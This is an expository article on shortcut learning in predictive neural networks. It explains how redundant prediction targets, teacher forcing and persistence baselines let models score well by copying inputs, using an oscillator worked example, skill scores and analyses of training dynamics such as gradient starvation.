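# Shortcut learning in predictive neural networks: how redundant targets let models copy their inputs instead of learning dynamics

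## Shortcuts, prediction targets and copying

Shortcut learning occurs when a neural network scores well by using a rule other than the one its designers intended. In networks that predict what comes next, that rule is often copying. The network outputs part of its input, or the difference between two parts, and its predictions look accurate until the situation changes. One cause is the choice of prediction target.

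Suppose a network receives four consecutive video frames, x₁ to x₄, and must output the differences x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₂, x₄ − x₃ and x₅ − x₄, where x₅ is the next frame. It already has both frames for the first three differences, so it can compute them by subtraction whatever the video shows, even random noise. Only x₅ − x₄ requires knowledge of how the scene moves.

Training works by comparison. The engineers choose a prediction target, meaning the quantity against which they compare the network's output, and a loss, a single number that grows with the mismatch. With squared error the loss in this case is

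L = ¼ ( ‖d₁ − (x₂ − x₁)‖² + ‖d₂ − (x₃ − x₂)‖² + ‖d₃ − (x₄ − x₃)‖² + ‖d₄ − (x₅ − x₄)‖² ),

where d₁ to d₄ are the network's outputs. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the network's internal parameters, example after example, in the direction that lowers L. The formula gives the fourth term no special weight. A network that subtracts correctly and always answers "no change" for the last difference brings the other three terms to zero, which removes about three quarters of the loss of an all-zero answer if the scene changes by similar amounts from frame to frame. It has learned nothing about motion.

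The shortcut works only if the network reads all four frames before producing its outputs. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook on neural networks, describes two ordinary designs for a forecaster, and neither allows the shortcut. One reads the whole sequence and predicts a single new element. The other is causal, giving one output per input position that depends only on elements at that position or earlier, so at the position of x₂ the network has to predict x₃ − x₂ without having seen x₃. The shortcut becomes possible when a network combines the two designs, producing an output for every position after reading the whole sequence. Losses over every consecutive difference are used in practice. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) describes one for video prediction, meant to reduce flicker and keep object motion consistent.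 Such a loss allows the shortcut only where the sequence includes frames that the network also receives as input.

### What counts as a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that odd failures in computer vision, language processing, game playing and hiring software were symptoms of one problem. They define a shortcut as a rule that passes an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test but fails an out-of-distribution test, under changes that the intended rule would handle. In the i.i.d. test, which is the usual practice, researchers split the available data at random, train the network on one part and test it on the other. Both parts come from the same distribution, so a good result shows only that the network handles new examples of the same sort. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ systematically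 from the training data.

Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, put the same idea in symbols. Let θ* stand for the parameters of the intended solution and θₛ for those of the shortcut, and let L_in and L_out be the average loss on the training distribution and on the changed one. Then

L_in(θₛ) ≈ L_in(θ*), but L_out(θₛ) ≫ L_out(θ*).

In a toy problem, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing once the researchers broke the link between location and shape, because it had learned to classify by location. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons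 were smaller. Both rules fit the training data as well as the rule a person would use, shape, so the data didn't indicate which rule was intended.

Geirhos and colleagues also give a medical example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest radiographs from three institutions to test how well pneumonia detectors carry over from one hospital system to another. Performance on scans from unfamiliar hospitals was surprisingly low. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could make a reasonably good guess from the hospital and its local rate of pneumonia.

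The traditional comparison for shortcut learning is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic for German audiences in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to the questioner's involuntary movements. It got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not. Machine-learning researchers borrowed the name, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) lists it among several overlapping terms for shortcut learning.

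A rule counts as a shortcut only relative to the rule that people intend the network to learn. Steinmann and colleagues describe a network that sorts birds into land and water species by looking at the background. This is a shortcut if the user wants to know about the bird, but it is the right method if the user wants to know about the habitat. In a predictive network, the intended rule is normally the dynamics, which is how the present state and any action taken determine the next state.

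### Redundant targets

Prediction allows a kind of shortcut that bird sorting does not. In their formal definition, Steinmann and colleagues treat input features and target features as separate sets, and a shortcut can arise when an irrelevant input feature correlates with the target. But when a network predicts the next state of a system, the input and target describe the same system a moment apart, so they overlap. A target is redundant if part of it can be worked out from the inputs without knowing how the system evolves. The overlap can be exact or approximate, or the training procedure can create it.

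It is exact when the part in question is a function of the inputs, as with the three subtractions above. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) faced a case of this in *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction*, where they trained a video model on still images as well. They turned each image into a sequence of three crops, each larger than the last, and had the model predict each crop from those before it. Since the crops can overlap, they counted the loss only over regions that no earlier crop had shown. Predicting the rest, they write, would amount to "reconstructing the input rather than inferring unseen content".

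Exact redundancy does not produce a shortcut by itself, because subtracting x₂ from x₃ is correct under any conditions, including ones absent from the training data. It does harm indirectly, because the one term that depends on the dynamics accounts for only part of the loss and the average score, so both can look good even when the network predicts that term poorly. The shortcut is whatever simple answer the network gives for that term, such as "no change" or "the same change as last time".

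More often the next value is only close to the last one. The copy predictor, which forecasters call persistence, returns the last visible value unchanged. Its accuracy depends partly on the horizon, the number of steps ahead being predicted, and it can be hard to beat when the horizon is short. Surazhsky, Elovici and Brafman (2026), in *Persistence Floors*, found this with a world model, a network that predicts future observations, usually given an agent's actions. Like many recent world models, theirs predicted latents, the vectors a network uses to represent observations internally, instead of images. The model explained 97.94% of the variance in its target, but copying the previous latent explained 99.62%, so the model's squared error was 5.4 times that of the copy.

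*ThinkJEPA* (2026) includes the same copying baseline and calls it a "sanity-check lower bound". A trained model can evidently score below it, though this does not seem typical of published work. The four released world models that Surazhsky and colleagues later measured all beat copying on every metric used for the visual latents. The comparison is still worth making each time. Geirhos and colleagues recommend checking whether baselines that use none of the intended features do suspiciously well, and the copy predictor is the obvious one to test for a predictive network.

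Actions can be as repetitive as frames. Wen and colleagues describe driving networks that learn from recordings of expert drivers to repeat the previous action, because consecutive actions in the recordings are nearly always the same. A car that has stopped at a red light then stays stopped when the light turns green. This copying is a shortcut in the full sense because it predicts the recorded actions well but fails when the network has to drive.

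Training itself can also put the answer into the input. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, taking its own earlier tokens as input. In training, engineers usually feed it the true earlier tokens instead, a practice called teacher forcing that is also used for video frames and latents. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) analyzes its effect on tasks that need planning. Predicting the tenth step of a solution from the question alone is as hard as the task's designers intended, but the question plus nine correct steps often gives the tenth away, and the network can learn to predict the tenth from the ninth. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat. They distinguish it from ordinary shortcuts, which connect the question itself to the answer, because it connects the revealed part of the answer to the rest.

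Approximate overlap and teacher forcing can together let a model copy its input. *One Prior, Two Dynamics* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a video predictor given the true preceding frames can copy the last one and bypass the action signal it was supposed to use. Teacher forcing can also hide the consequences during testing. If a test supplies the true latent at every step, the measured error stays at its one-step level however long the sequence is, at least for data whose statistics do not drift. In use, a world model has to run on its own outputs, and its error then grows with the horizon even when the one-step fit is exact, according to *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026).

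### Overfitting, leakage and collapse

Copying is easy to confuse with better-known failures such as overfitting. A network overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples and then gets new examples from the same distribution wrong. The copy predictor has no parameters to fit to such peculiarities, and it performs about as well on new frames as on old ones, so more training data doesn't fix copying. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue the same for revealed answers, since a network with infinite training data could still fit the easy steps by cheating. In their experiments, the networks did fail on new problems from the training distribution, which resembles overfitting, but the cheat itself carried over to those problems almost perfectly in nearly every setting.

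Data leakage is harder to distinguish from copying. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines it as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. The paper compiles reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. In the textbook case, test examples end up in the training set and inflate the score, and a clean split fixes the problem. A clean split doesn't prevent copying, because the last frame is a legitimate input that will also be available when the model is in use.

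Their taxonomy, however, covers more than the textbook case. It includes features that a model should not have, such as a patient's blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure, which is similar to revealing the answer under teacher forcing. It also classifies the pneumonia scans as leakage, under sampling bias. The categories therefore overlap in some cases, and a practical test for a doubtful one is whether the suspicious input will still be available and correct when the model is in use.

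Representation collapse can occur only when a network learns its own latents. If the encoder, which turns observations into latents, trains together with the predictor, the two can reach zero prediction error by mapping every observation to the same vector. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) stresses that such a model is useless for anything else. World models that learn this way therefore include a safeguard, such as a penalty on latents that vary too little. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) lists several of these safeguards.

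A penalty against collapse does not always prevent copying. The latents of different scenes can be well spread out while the predictor still returns the current latent. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) offers roughly this explanation, as a hypothesis, for a model that planned badly despite having such a penalty. In this account, the moving bodies contributed little to the change between frames, so the encoder dropped them and the predictor copied the current latent forward.

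### When copying is correct

Most of a video frame usually matches the previous one, so a correct prediction must reproduce static content such as parked cars and walls. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a model on this observation in *Inertial Video World Models*. The model keeps a memory of the scene, moves the stored content according to the motion it predicts from the current action, and then uses a learned gate to overwrite what movement alone cannot explain. Where the predicted motion is zero, the moving step leaves the stored content unchanged.

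On recordings of robots handling objects, the model's mean squared pixel error over 32 predicted frames was 0.0051, compared with 0.0086 for the best of four earlier models. Because the comparison is between whole systems, it cannot show how much of the gain comes from copying content forward. It does show that a model that copies by default can predict well if another part of it works out what moves and where. Copying is a fault only where it replaces learning the dynamics. A model can correctly copy the table under the robot's arm, but it has to predict the motion of a cup that the arm is about to push.

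## How much of the loss copying can remove

It is possible to calculate what a copying rule will score before training any network. Split the target y into two parts,

y = g(x) + r,

where x stands for the inputs, g(x) for what a rule can compute from them without knowing the dynamics, and r for the remainder. For the copy predictor, g(x) is the last visible value and r is the change that follows it. The network's output ŷ splits in the same way: subtract g(x) and call the rest r̂. The g(x) terms then cancel in the squared error,

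E‖ŷ − y‖² = E‖r̂ − r‖²,

where E means the average over the data. A network that returns g(x) and nothing more has r̂ = 0, so its error is E‖r‖². A network that ignores its inputs and always returns the average target has an error equal to the target's variance, S. Copying therefore removes S − E‖r‖² of the loss, and anything the network learns about the dynamics can only reduce what is left.

Researchers often report the result as R², which is 1 − error/S. A perfect prediction gives an R² of 1, always predicting the average gives 0, and doing worse than the average gives a negative value.

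### An oscillator

A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring is a simple example. Its position at sample t is x(t) = A cos(θt + φ), where A is the amplitude, φ sets the starting point, and θ is the angle the oscillation advances between samples. At θ = 0.1, a full cycle of 2π radians takes about 63 samples. The network has to predict x(t+1) from the positions up to x(t).

The mean squared difference between consecutive positions is 2(1 − cos θ) times the variance. For θ = 0.1, this factor is 0.00999, so copying the last value leaves about 1% of the variance unexplained and has an R² of 0.99.

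A slightly better rule extends the last velocity, predicting x(t) + (x(t) − x(t−1)). Its error is

x(t+1) − 2x(t) + x(t−1) = −2(1 − cos θ)·x(t).

The share of the variance that it leaves is the square of the copy predictor's share, about 0.01%. The right-hand side of the equation is the pull of the spring, which points back towards the rest position and grows with the distance from it. Adding this pull to the prediction gives the exact rule,

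x(t+1) = 2cos θ·x(t) − x(t−1),

which leaves no error at all.

So the spring, which makes the weight oscillate, accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variance in the target. A network can ignore the spring completely and still have an R² of 0.9999. If that network runs on its own outputs from the middle of a swing, the weight's predicted position moves at a constant velocity, and half a cycle later it is wrong by about three times A.

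Coarser sampling makes the difference visible. With θ = 0.5, each cycle has only about 13 samples, so the weight moves much further between samples.

| Rule | Variance left at 0.1 radian | Variance left at 0.5 radian |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the last value | 1.0% | 24% |
| Extend the last velocity | 0.01% | 6.0% |
| Exact rule | 0 | 0 |

The same calculation works for other data. Surazhsky and colleagues show that if the statistics of the data do not change over time, copying has an R² of 2ρ − 1, where ρ is the correlation between the last visible value and the target. For the oscillator, ρ is cos θ. This R² depends only on the data and the sampling rate, not on the model. Copying does worse than predicting the average when ρ is below one half, which for the oscillator means fewer than six samples per cycle.

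A longer horizon usually weakens copying in the same way. Predicting five steps ahead at 0.1 radian per step leaves the copy predictor with the same 24% of the loss. But the effect depends on the system. After one full cycle the oscillator is back where it started, so copying is almost exact again. Surazhsky and colleagues discuss robot force measurements for which copying had an R² of 0.65 at one step and 0.24 at four steps. If the correlation had decayed at a constant rate, the R² at four steps would have been below zero. They recommend measuring copying's R² at every horizon.

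Martinez, Black and Romero (2017) found in *On human motion prediction using recurrent neural networks* that repeating the last observed pose predicted joint angles in real human movement better than three published networks did. For walking, repeating the pose gave an error of 0.39 at 80 milliseconds and 1.15 at 400. One of the networks, structured around the parts of the body, had errors of 0.81 and 1.30, about twice the error of copying at 80 milliseconds but only 13% higher at 400.

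### Targets that contain a visible part

The four oscillator differences from the previous section all have the same variance, so a network that computes three by subtracting its inputs and predicts zero for the fourth gets an R² of 0.75. If it instead repeats the last visible difference as its prediction for the fourth, it leaves 1% of the fourth's variance unexplained, which is 0.25% of the total, and its R² is 0.9975. Subtraction explains a larger share of the variance when the input is longer. With sixteen differences, fifteen of them visible, subtraction alone gives an R² of 0.94.

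Centred velocities hide the overlap better. A common way to estimate the velocity at time t is to take the positions on either side of it:

v(t) = (x(t+1) − x(t−1))/2 = ½(x(t+1) − x(t)) + ½(x(t) − x(t−1)).

A data file will label v(t) = (x(t+1) − x(t−1))/2 as the velocity at time t. This value is half the last difference, x(t) − x(t−1), which the network can compute from its inputs, plus half the next difference, x(t+1) − x(t), which depends on the next position. If the network returns only the first half, its error is about half the size of the target, or a quarter once squared, so R² is about 0.75. Returning the whole of the last difference raises R² to 0.9975. Using v(t) as an input causes a different problem, because the network can then recover the next position exactly as x(t−1) + 2v(t).

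Running totals overlap too. If the target is the sum of the last k monthly values, next month's total adds one new month and drops the oldest, so the two totals share k − 1 months. If the months are independent and equally variable, the total has k times the variance of one month. The error from copying the current total has twice the variance of one month, so copying leaves 2/k of the target's variance.

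In *Evaluation of machine-learning and deep-learning SPEI drought forecasts against persistence across timescales*, Ahnaf and Sarkar (2026) forecast an index of this type for Bangladesh. The index compares rainfall with evaporation over the last 3, 6 or 12 months. Real months are not independent, and the index rescales the totals, but the simple formula is still close to the measured results. It gives copying an R² of 0.33, 0.67 and 0.83 for the three windows, and the measured values one month ahead were 0.315, 0.565 and 0.850.

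A model can do better than copying without predicting any weather. The value for the month about to drop out is already in the record, so the model can subtract it and add an average value for the new month. In the simplified case, this leaves 1/k of the variance unexplained, half as much as copying does.

### The skill score

The skill score measures a model's error against the copy predictor's:

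skill = 1 − (model's error)/(copy predictor's error) = 1 − (1 − R²)/(1 − R²_copy).

Skill is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for copying, and negative for a model that does worse than copying. On the oscillator at 0.1 radian, a network with an R² of 0.995 has a skill of only 0.5, because its error is 0.005 and the copy predictor's is 0.01.

Meteorologists have long scored forecasts in this way. *Forecast verification*, a reference site they maintain, explains that forecasts may be more accurate because the weather is easier to forecast, and that skill takes this into account. Other fields are less consistent. Surazhsky and colleagues checked 20 recent papers on world models and found that 14 reported how well their models predicted, but 11 of those gave no simple baseline. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) describes the same omission in stock-index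 forecasting, where readers can't tell from an error in index points whether a network has learned anything useful unless they also know the error of repeating yesterday's close.

The drought forecasts show how much comparison with copying can change a result. For the 12-month index, the best model had an R² of 0.872 one month ahead, the highest accuracy in the study. Copying had an R² of 0.850, so the model's skill was 0.148, with a 95% interval that included zero. Ahnaf and Sarkar calculate that converting a difference in R² to skill multiplies it by 1/(1 − R²_copy), which is 6.65 here and 100 for the oscillator at 0.1 radian. When they retrained the 12-month model for a three-month lead from five random starting points, its skill ranged from −0.70 to +0.17, so a single run could have shown it doing either worse or better than copying.

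Another advantage of skill is that the variance S cancels out of it. World models often represent a frame as a grid of patches with several hundred numbers each, and researchers can calculate R² over these numbers in different ways. Some ways count permanent differences between patches, or between the numbers within a patch, as variance, which raises the R² of a model that reproduces them. Surazhsky and colleagues scored the same predictions from an untrained network in two such ways and got R² values of 0.54 and −0.57, but a skill of −28.4 both times.

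A high skill score doesn't prove that a network has learned the dynamics. On the oscillator, extending the last velocity has a skill of 0.99 even though it leaves out the spring. A network with a long enough input could also reach a skill of 0.97 by looking back one cycle and copying the value from 63 samples before the target. Zhang and Gilpin (2025) report in *Context Parroting* that the forecasting model Chronos often does something similar, finding an earlier stretch of its input that resembles the latest one and copying what came next. They suggest this kind of copying as a baseline.

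The copy predictor can also be too weak a baseline. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, notes that forecasters generally agree to judge forecasts against the most accurate naive method. This may be copying or the long-term average, but the best weighted mixture of the two is more accurate than either. For data whose statistics do not drift, the mixture has an R² of ρ², which exceeds the copy predictor's by (1 − ρ)². The difference is negligible when consecutive values are nearly identical and grows as ρ falls.

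It was large for the 3-month drought index at a lead of three months, where the two windows share no months. Copying had an R² of −0.989, almost exactly the −1 that the formula gives for unrelated values. One model had a skill of 0.439, the highest in the study, yet it detected none of the 119 drought months in the test period. Its R² was −0.115, so it was less accurate than always forecasting the test period's average. Most of its apparent skill came from staying near the average while the copy predictor repeated old extremes.

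### What an average can hide

A score over several components is an average of their separate scores, weighted by how much each one varies. *MultiEcho* (2026) derives this for R². If η is the redundant components' share of the total variance, then

R²_total = η·R²_redundant + (1 − η)·R²_rest.

With the four differences, η is 0.75 and subtraction makes R²_redundant equal to 1, so the total R² is 0.75 plus a quarter of the R² on the unseen difference. A network with a total R² of 0.99 therefore has an R² of only 0.96 on the unseen difference. Repeating the last seen difference would have given an R² of 0.99 on the unseen one, with a quarter of the network's error.

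Averaging can also inflate skill. Surazhsky and colleagues point out that a signal that changes quickly but is trivial to predict, such as a step counter, increases the copy predictor's error without increasing the model's. Suppose the target includes the oscillator's position and a clock signal that alternates between +1 and −1, both with a variance of 1. Copying the clock always gives a squared error of 4. A network that flips the clock and only copies the position has a skill of 0.9975.

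Rare events also have little effect on the average loss. Suppose a rigid wall stands at the oscillator's rest position, the weight bounces off it without losing speed, and one bounce occurs in 1,000 predictions made at steps of 0.1 radian. A network that has learned the exact rule for the free oscillator, but nothing about the wall, gets two predictions wrong: the one that should have included the bounce, and the next one, which still uses a position from before it. Averaged over all 1,000 predictions, the two squared errors add up to at most 0.008% of the variance. A network that handled the wall perfectly but otherwise just extended the last velocity would leave about 0.01%, so it would rank lower.

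The ranking reverses if the networks have to predict the half cycle after the bounce without seeing it. The network with no wall predicts that the weight will keep going straight through, which is the mirror image of the real motion. Its squared error over that half cycle is four times that of always guessing the rest position.

Learned models of chaotic systems also make their largest errors in unusual states. *Dynamics-Aware Weighting for Deep Learning Forecasts of Chaotic Systems* (2026) sorts test states into five equal groups by local dimension, a measure of how complex the system's motion is around a given state. With all four training methods, the one-step error rose from each group to the next as local dimension increased. Giving the complex states more weight in the loss reduced the error in both complex and simpler states. *Forecast verification* recommends a similar precaution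 for testing. It suggests scoring different conditions separately, because pooled results lean towards the most common ones, such as days without severe weather.

### Why the best predictor stays the same

Let the target consist of components g(x) that the inputs determine exactly and other components u that they do not. The loss is

L = E‖h(x) − g(x)‖² + E‖f(x) − u‖²,

where h and f are the network's outputs for the two groups. If the network is flexible enough to adjust h and f independently, the loss is lowest when h(x) equals g(x) and f(x) equals the average value of u for the given inputs. Since f does not appear in the first term, removing that term leaves the best f unchanged. Multiplying either term by a positive weight makes no difference either. A network with unlimited capacity, data and training time would therefore learn the exact oscillator rule from all four differences, just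 as it would from the last one alone.

This holds only while the target is fixed. A network that also learns its own target can change u to make it easier to predict, which moves the optimum.

With a fixed target, the harm comes from the limits of real training, such as limited time. On the four differences, a network can remove 99.75% of the initial loss by subtracting and repeating the last difference. Learning about the spring can remove only the last 0.25%. Networks tend to learn the large, simple parts of a target first, so engineers who stop training when the loss curve looks flat may stop before the network has learned about the spring. Measurement noise can make the remaining gain even harder to find.

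When capacity is limited, redundant targets can make the useful prediction worse even if training runs to the end. A linear network that has to pass everything through a single number can predict x₅ − x₄ without error if that is its only target. If it has to predict all four differences, it needs two numbers, such as a position and a velocity. With only one, it minimizes the total loss by tracking the middle of the sequence. This gives an overall R² of 0.988 but leaves 2.2% of the variance of x₅ − x₄ unexplained, more than twice what repeating the last difference would leave.

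The weights in the loss matter once there is such competition. Surazhsky and colleagues may have found a case in a released world model that predicts both images and the agent's own physical state. In one simulated environment, its prediction of the physical state had an R² of 0.956, while copying had 0.979, which gives a skill of −1.12. They suggest that the loss for the physical state may have been too small beside the loss for 384 visual dimensions to influence training much. They did not test this and could not rule out a fault in their own measurement for that environment.

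Researchers may discard a good model if a worse one has a misleadingly high score. Surazhsky and colleagues trained two versions of their own navigation model that differed only in how many pieces the encoder divided each observation into. The version with one piece had an R² of 0.869 and the version with four had 0.938, so the second looked better. But copying scored 0.279 on the first version's target and 0.989 on the second's. Relative to copying, the first version had a skill of 0.82 and the second a skill of −4.45.

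## Why training finds the copying solution first

Redundant targets affect which predictor training reaches first, but not which predictor is best. For a linear predictor, a short calculation gives the delay between learning to copy and learning the dynamics. Networks with hidden layers are harder to analyse, and they can still be biased towards easy features after training ends.

### A linear predictor of the oscillator

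Take the oscillator at 0.1 radian per sample again, and a predictor with only two weights:

x̂(t+1) = w₁·x(t) + w₂·x(t−1).

The exact rule has w₁ = 2cos θ ≈ 1.99 and w₂ = −1. Training starts with both weights at zero and uses gradient descent, which lowers the squared error in small steps.

Progress is easier to follow after rewriting the prediction in terms of the sum and the difference of the two inputs:

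x̂(t+1) = p·[x(t) + x(t−1)] + q·[x(t) − x(t−1)].

The sum is twice the recent average position, so p is the weight on the level, while q is the weight on the velocity. The exact rule has p = 0.495 and q = 1.495. Because the sum and the difference are uncorrelated, gradient descent learns p and q independently. After k steps, the fraction of each weight still to be learned is

(1 − ηλ)ᵏ,

where η is the step size and λ is proportional to the variance of the quantity that the weight multiplies. The ratio of the two variances is

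(1 + cos θ)/(1 − cos θ) = cot²(θ/2) ≈ 400,

so the weight on the level learns about 400 times faster than the weight on the velocity. With a step size that removes 1% of the remaining error in p at every step, training goes as follows.

| Training steps | Level weight learned | Velocity weight learned | Variance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 99% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| 16,000 | 100% | 33% | 1.0%, same as copying |
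| 108,000 | 100% | 93% | 0.01%, same as extending the last velocity |

After 460 steps the predictor computes 0.51·x(t) + 0.47·x(t−1), which is roughly the average of the last two values. In video this would be a blend of two frames. The average lags a step and a half behind the target, so its squared error is 2.2 times the copy predictor's. Its R² is still 0.978, and the loss curve looks flat because another 460 steps lower the unexplained variance only from 2.19% to 2.13%. Matching the copy predictor's error takes 35 times as long as reaching the average.

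A two-layer linear network also starts by averaging the oscillator's two inputs. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) shows that, in two-layer linear networks with small initial weights, the weights first grow in proportion to each input's correlation with the target. For the oscillator these correlations are 0.995 and 0.980, so the two inputs get nearly equal weight. *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (2026) uses the effective rank, which is the total variance of the inputs divided by their variance along the direction in which they vary most. Two unrelated inputs of equal variance have an effective rank of 2. The oscillator's inputs have an effective rank of 1.0025, which explains why the network treats them almost like a single input early in training.

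Faster sampling widens the gap. At 0.05 radian per sample, the model learns the level about 1,600 times faster than the velocity, compared with only 15 times faster at 0.5 radian. A higher frame rate therefore delays learning about motion here, although engineers would normally regard it as better data.

Rescaling the inputs removes the delay. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, studied a similar problem, in which a network had to find the corners in a curve made of straight segments. The solution is a filter that adds the outer two of three neighbouring values and subtracts twice the middle one. On the oscillator, the same filter gives the pull of the spring. For a curve with n points, gradient descent needs on the order of n³ steps to learn the filter's three weights. After whitening, which transforms the inputs so that every direction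 has the same variance, the number of steps no longer depends on n. A deeper network trained on the original curves still missed the corners. For the oscillator, whitening means supplying the sum and the difference, scaled to the same variance, and gradient descent then learns p and q equally fast.

The order of learning also depends on the optimisation method. *On the Benefits of Large Learning Rates for Kernel Methods* (2022) shows that very large steps can reverse this order, because the weights on high-variance directions overshoot back and forth while the others settle. On the oscillator, this happens only in the top 0.25% of stable step sizes. The Adam optimiser divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues found in *The Rich and the Simple* that Adam is less prone to settling on simple solutions than plain gradient descent. On the oscillator,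 Adam should still reach the average first, since both weights initially move upwards, but it should move away from it sooner because a small gradient no longer means a small step.

### Predictivity and availability

The linear predictor does reach the exact rule, given enough steps. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) found a bias in nonlinear networks that remains after training. They studied classifiers and distinguished two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the correct label. Availability covers whatever makes a model more likely to use the feature than its predictivity would justify, such as how easy it is to extract from the input.

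The researchers generated artificial data so they could vary predictivity and availability separately. Each example belongs to one of two classes and has two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign gives the right class. The researchers multiplied each number by an amplification factor, placed it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and added the two results to make the input. A more amplified feature is more available. They could also make a feature less available by passing it through random nonlinear layers, which a classifier would have to undo.

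The two features were correlated, so even an ideal classifier could seem to rely on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the statistically optimal classifier. When both features predicted the class 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more amplified one. With an amplification ratio of 64, they relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier did even when it predicted the class only 85% of the time, and this bias was larger in deeper networks.

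Linear networks showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. This was true of both ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and Tanh units, which squeeze values into the range from −1 to 1. These results do not contradict the oscillator calculation, because that calculation concerns how long learning takes, whereas Hermann and colleagues measured what networks relied on after training.

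They also proved a version of the result using the neural tangent kernel. In a very wide network, each parameter hardly moves during training, so the network behaves like a linear model with a fixed set of nonlinear features, and a function called the kernel describes those features. Let a₁ and a₂ be the amplifications of the two features, and μ₁ and μ₂ their average values in the positive class, which increase with predictivity. For each feature, Hermann and colleagues calculated a sensitivity ζ, which measures how strongly the network's predictions depend on that feature's amplification. In a linear network the two sensitivities are always equal. With ReLU units,

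|ζ₁| − |ζ₂| ∝ a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²,

so the network favours whichever feature has the larger product of a and μ. By this formula, a feature with a predictivity of 85% outweighs one with 90% as soon as its amplification is 1.24 times larger.

The proof assumes a two-layer network and tightly clustered data, and it replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. It establishes the direction of the bias but does not show that the bias is large. The difference between the sensitivities first appears in the ninth derivative.

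The experiments used class labels, so applying these results to prediction is an inference. It seems reasonable because the last frame has both properties. It predicts the next frame well, and its static content usually covers most of the picture. In another experiment, Hermann and colleagues drew two shapes whose colours indicated the class and made one shape larger. A ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied more on the larger shape even when its colour predicted the class less reliably.

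### Gradient starvation

An easy feature can also remove most of the training signal for a harder one. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, a loss that penalises a low probability for the correct class. If the network gives the correct class a probability P, the example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1 − P. Once an easy feature has raised P to 0.99, that contribution is a hundredth of its maximum, so the example does little to train the network on any other feature it contains.

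Their theorem considers a class in which every example has one feature and only a fraction λ also has a second. Neither feature ever occurs in the other class, so each identifies the class perfectly. Suppose training stops when the network is at least 1 − δ confident on every example of the class. Its confidence on an example with only the second feature is then at most

1 / (1 + ((1 − δ)/δ)^(−λ)).

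If a tenth of the examples have the second feature and training continues to 99.99% confidence, this limit is only 72%. The proof requires strong assumptions, including that examples from different classes activate separate sets of units at the start.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues then tested a practical network by brightening photographs of dogs and darkening photographs of cats. The trained network classified every altered test image correctly but got only 43.2% of the original photographs right, which is worse than guessing. The training images still showed ears and whiskers, but the network had not learned to use them.

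*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proved that when two features are coupled in a very wide network trained with cross-entropy, strengthening the dominant feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The paper illustrates the problem with a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network can fit the whole book by learning to follow the arrows, which leaves no error to drive it to learn chess.

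The researchers also used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour matches the label in most training images but conflicts with it in most test images. Standard training reached a test accuracy of 23.7%. A penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming too confident, raised this to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. The penalised network still learned colour, but it also learned shape. The researchers tuned the penalty using the test images, so the result shows that the network could learn shape, but not that users could find the right setting without such images.

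The theorem does not apply to the oscillator. A linear or very wide network trained with squared error learns each direction independently, as with p and q. The gradient for the velocity is small from the start, and learning the level does not reduce it further. Forecasting models that use squared error may therefore only be slow to learn the dynamics, whereas actual starvation can occur in models that choose among discrete answers with cross-entropy, including language models. This distinction is less reliable in ordinary nonlinear networks, where different features share weights.

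### Features as competing strategies

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) models how the balance between two features shifts during training as a game whose players are the training examples. Each example's strategy is to push the network's parameters towards either the shortcut or the core feature, and its payoff is the reduction in its own loss. In the next round, more examples adopt the strategy with the higher payoff, while a few switch at random.

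Each strategy works best when many other examples are using it, so training can settle on either one. The shortcut has an early advantage because networks tend to learn high-variance features first, as with the oscillator. In Li and colleagues' version of Colored MNIST, colour accounted for 25.43% of the variance in the images and digit class for 16.61%. Once the network has learned much of the shortcut, however, the core feature can become the more effective strategy because learning it would remove more of the remaining loss.

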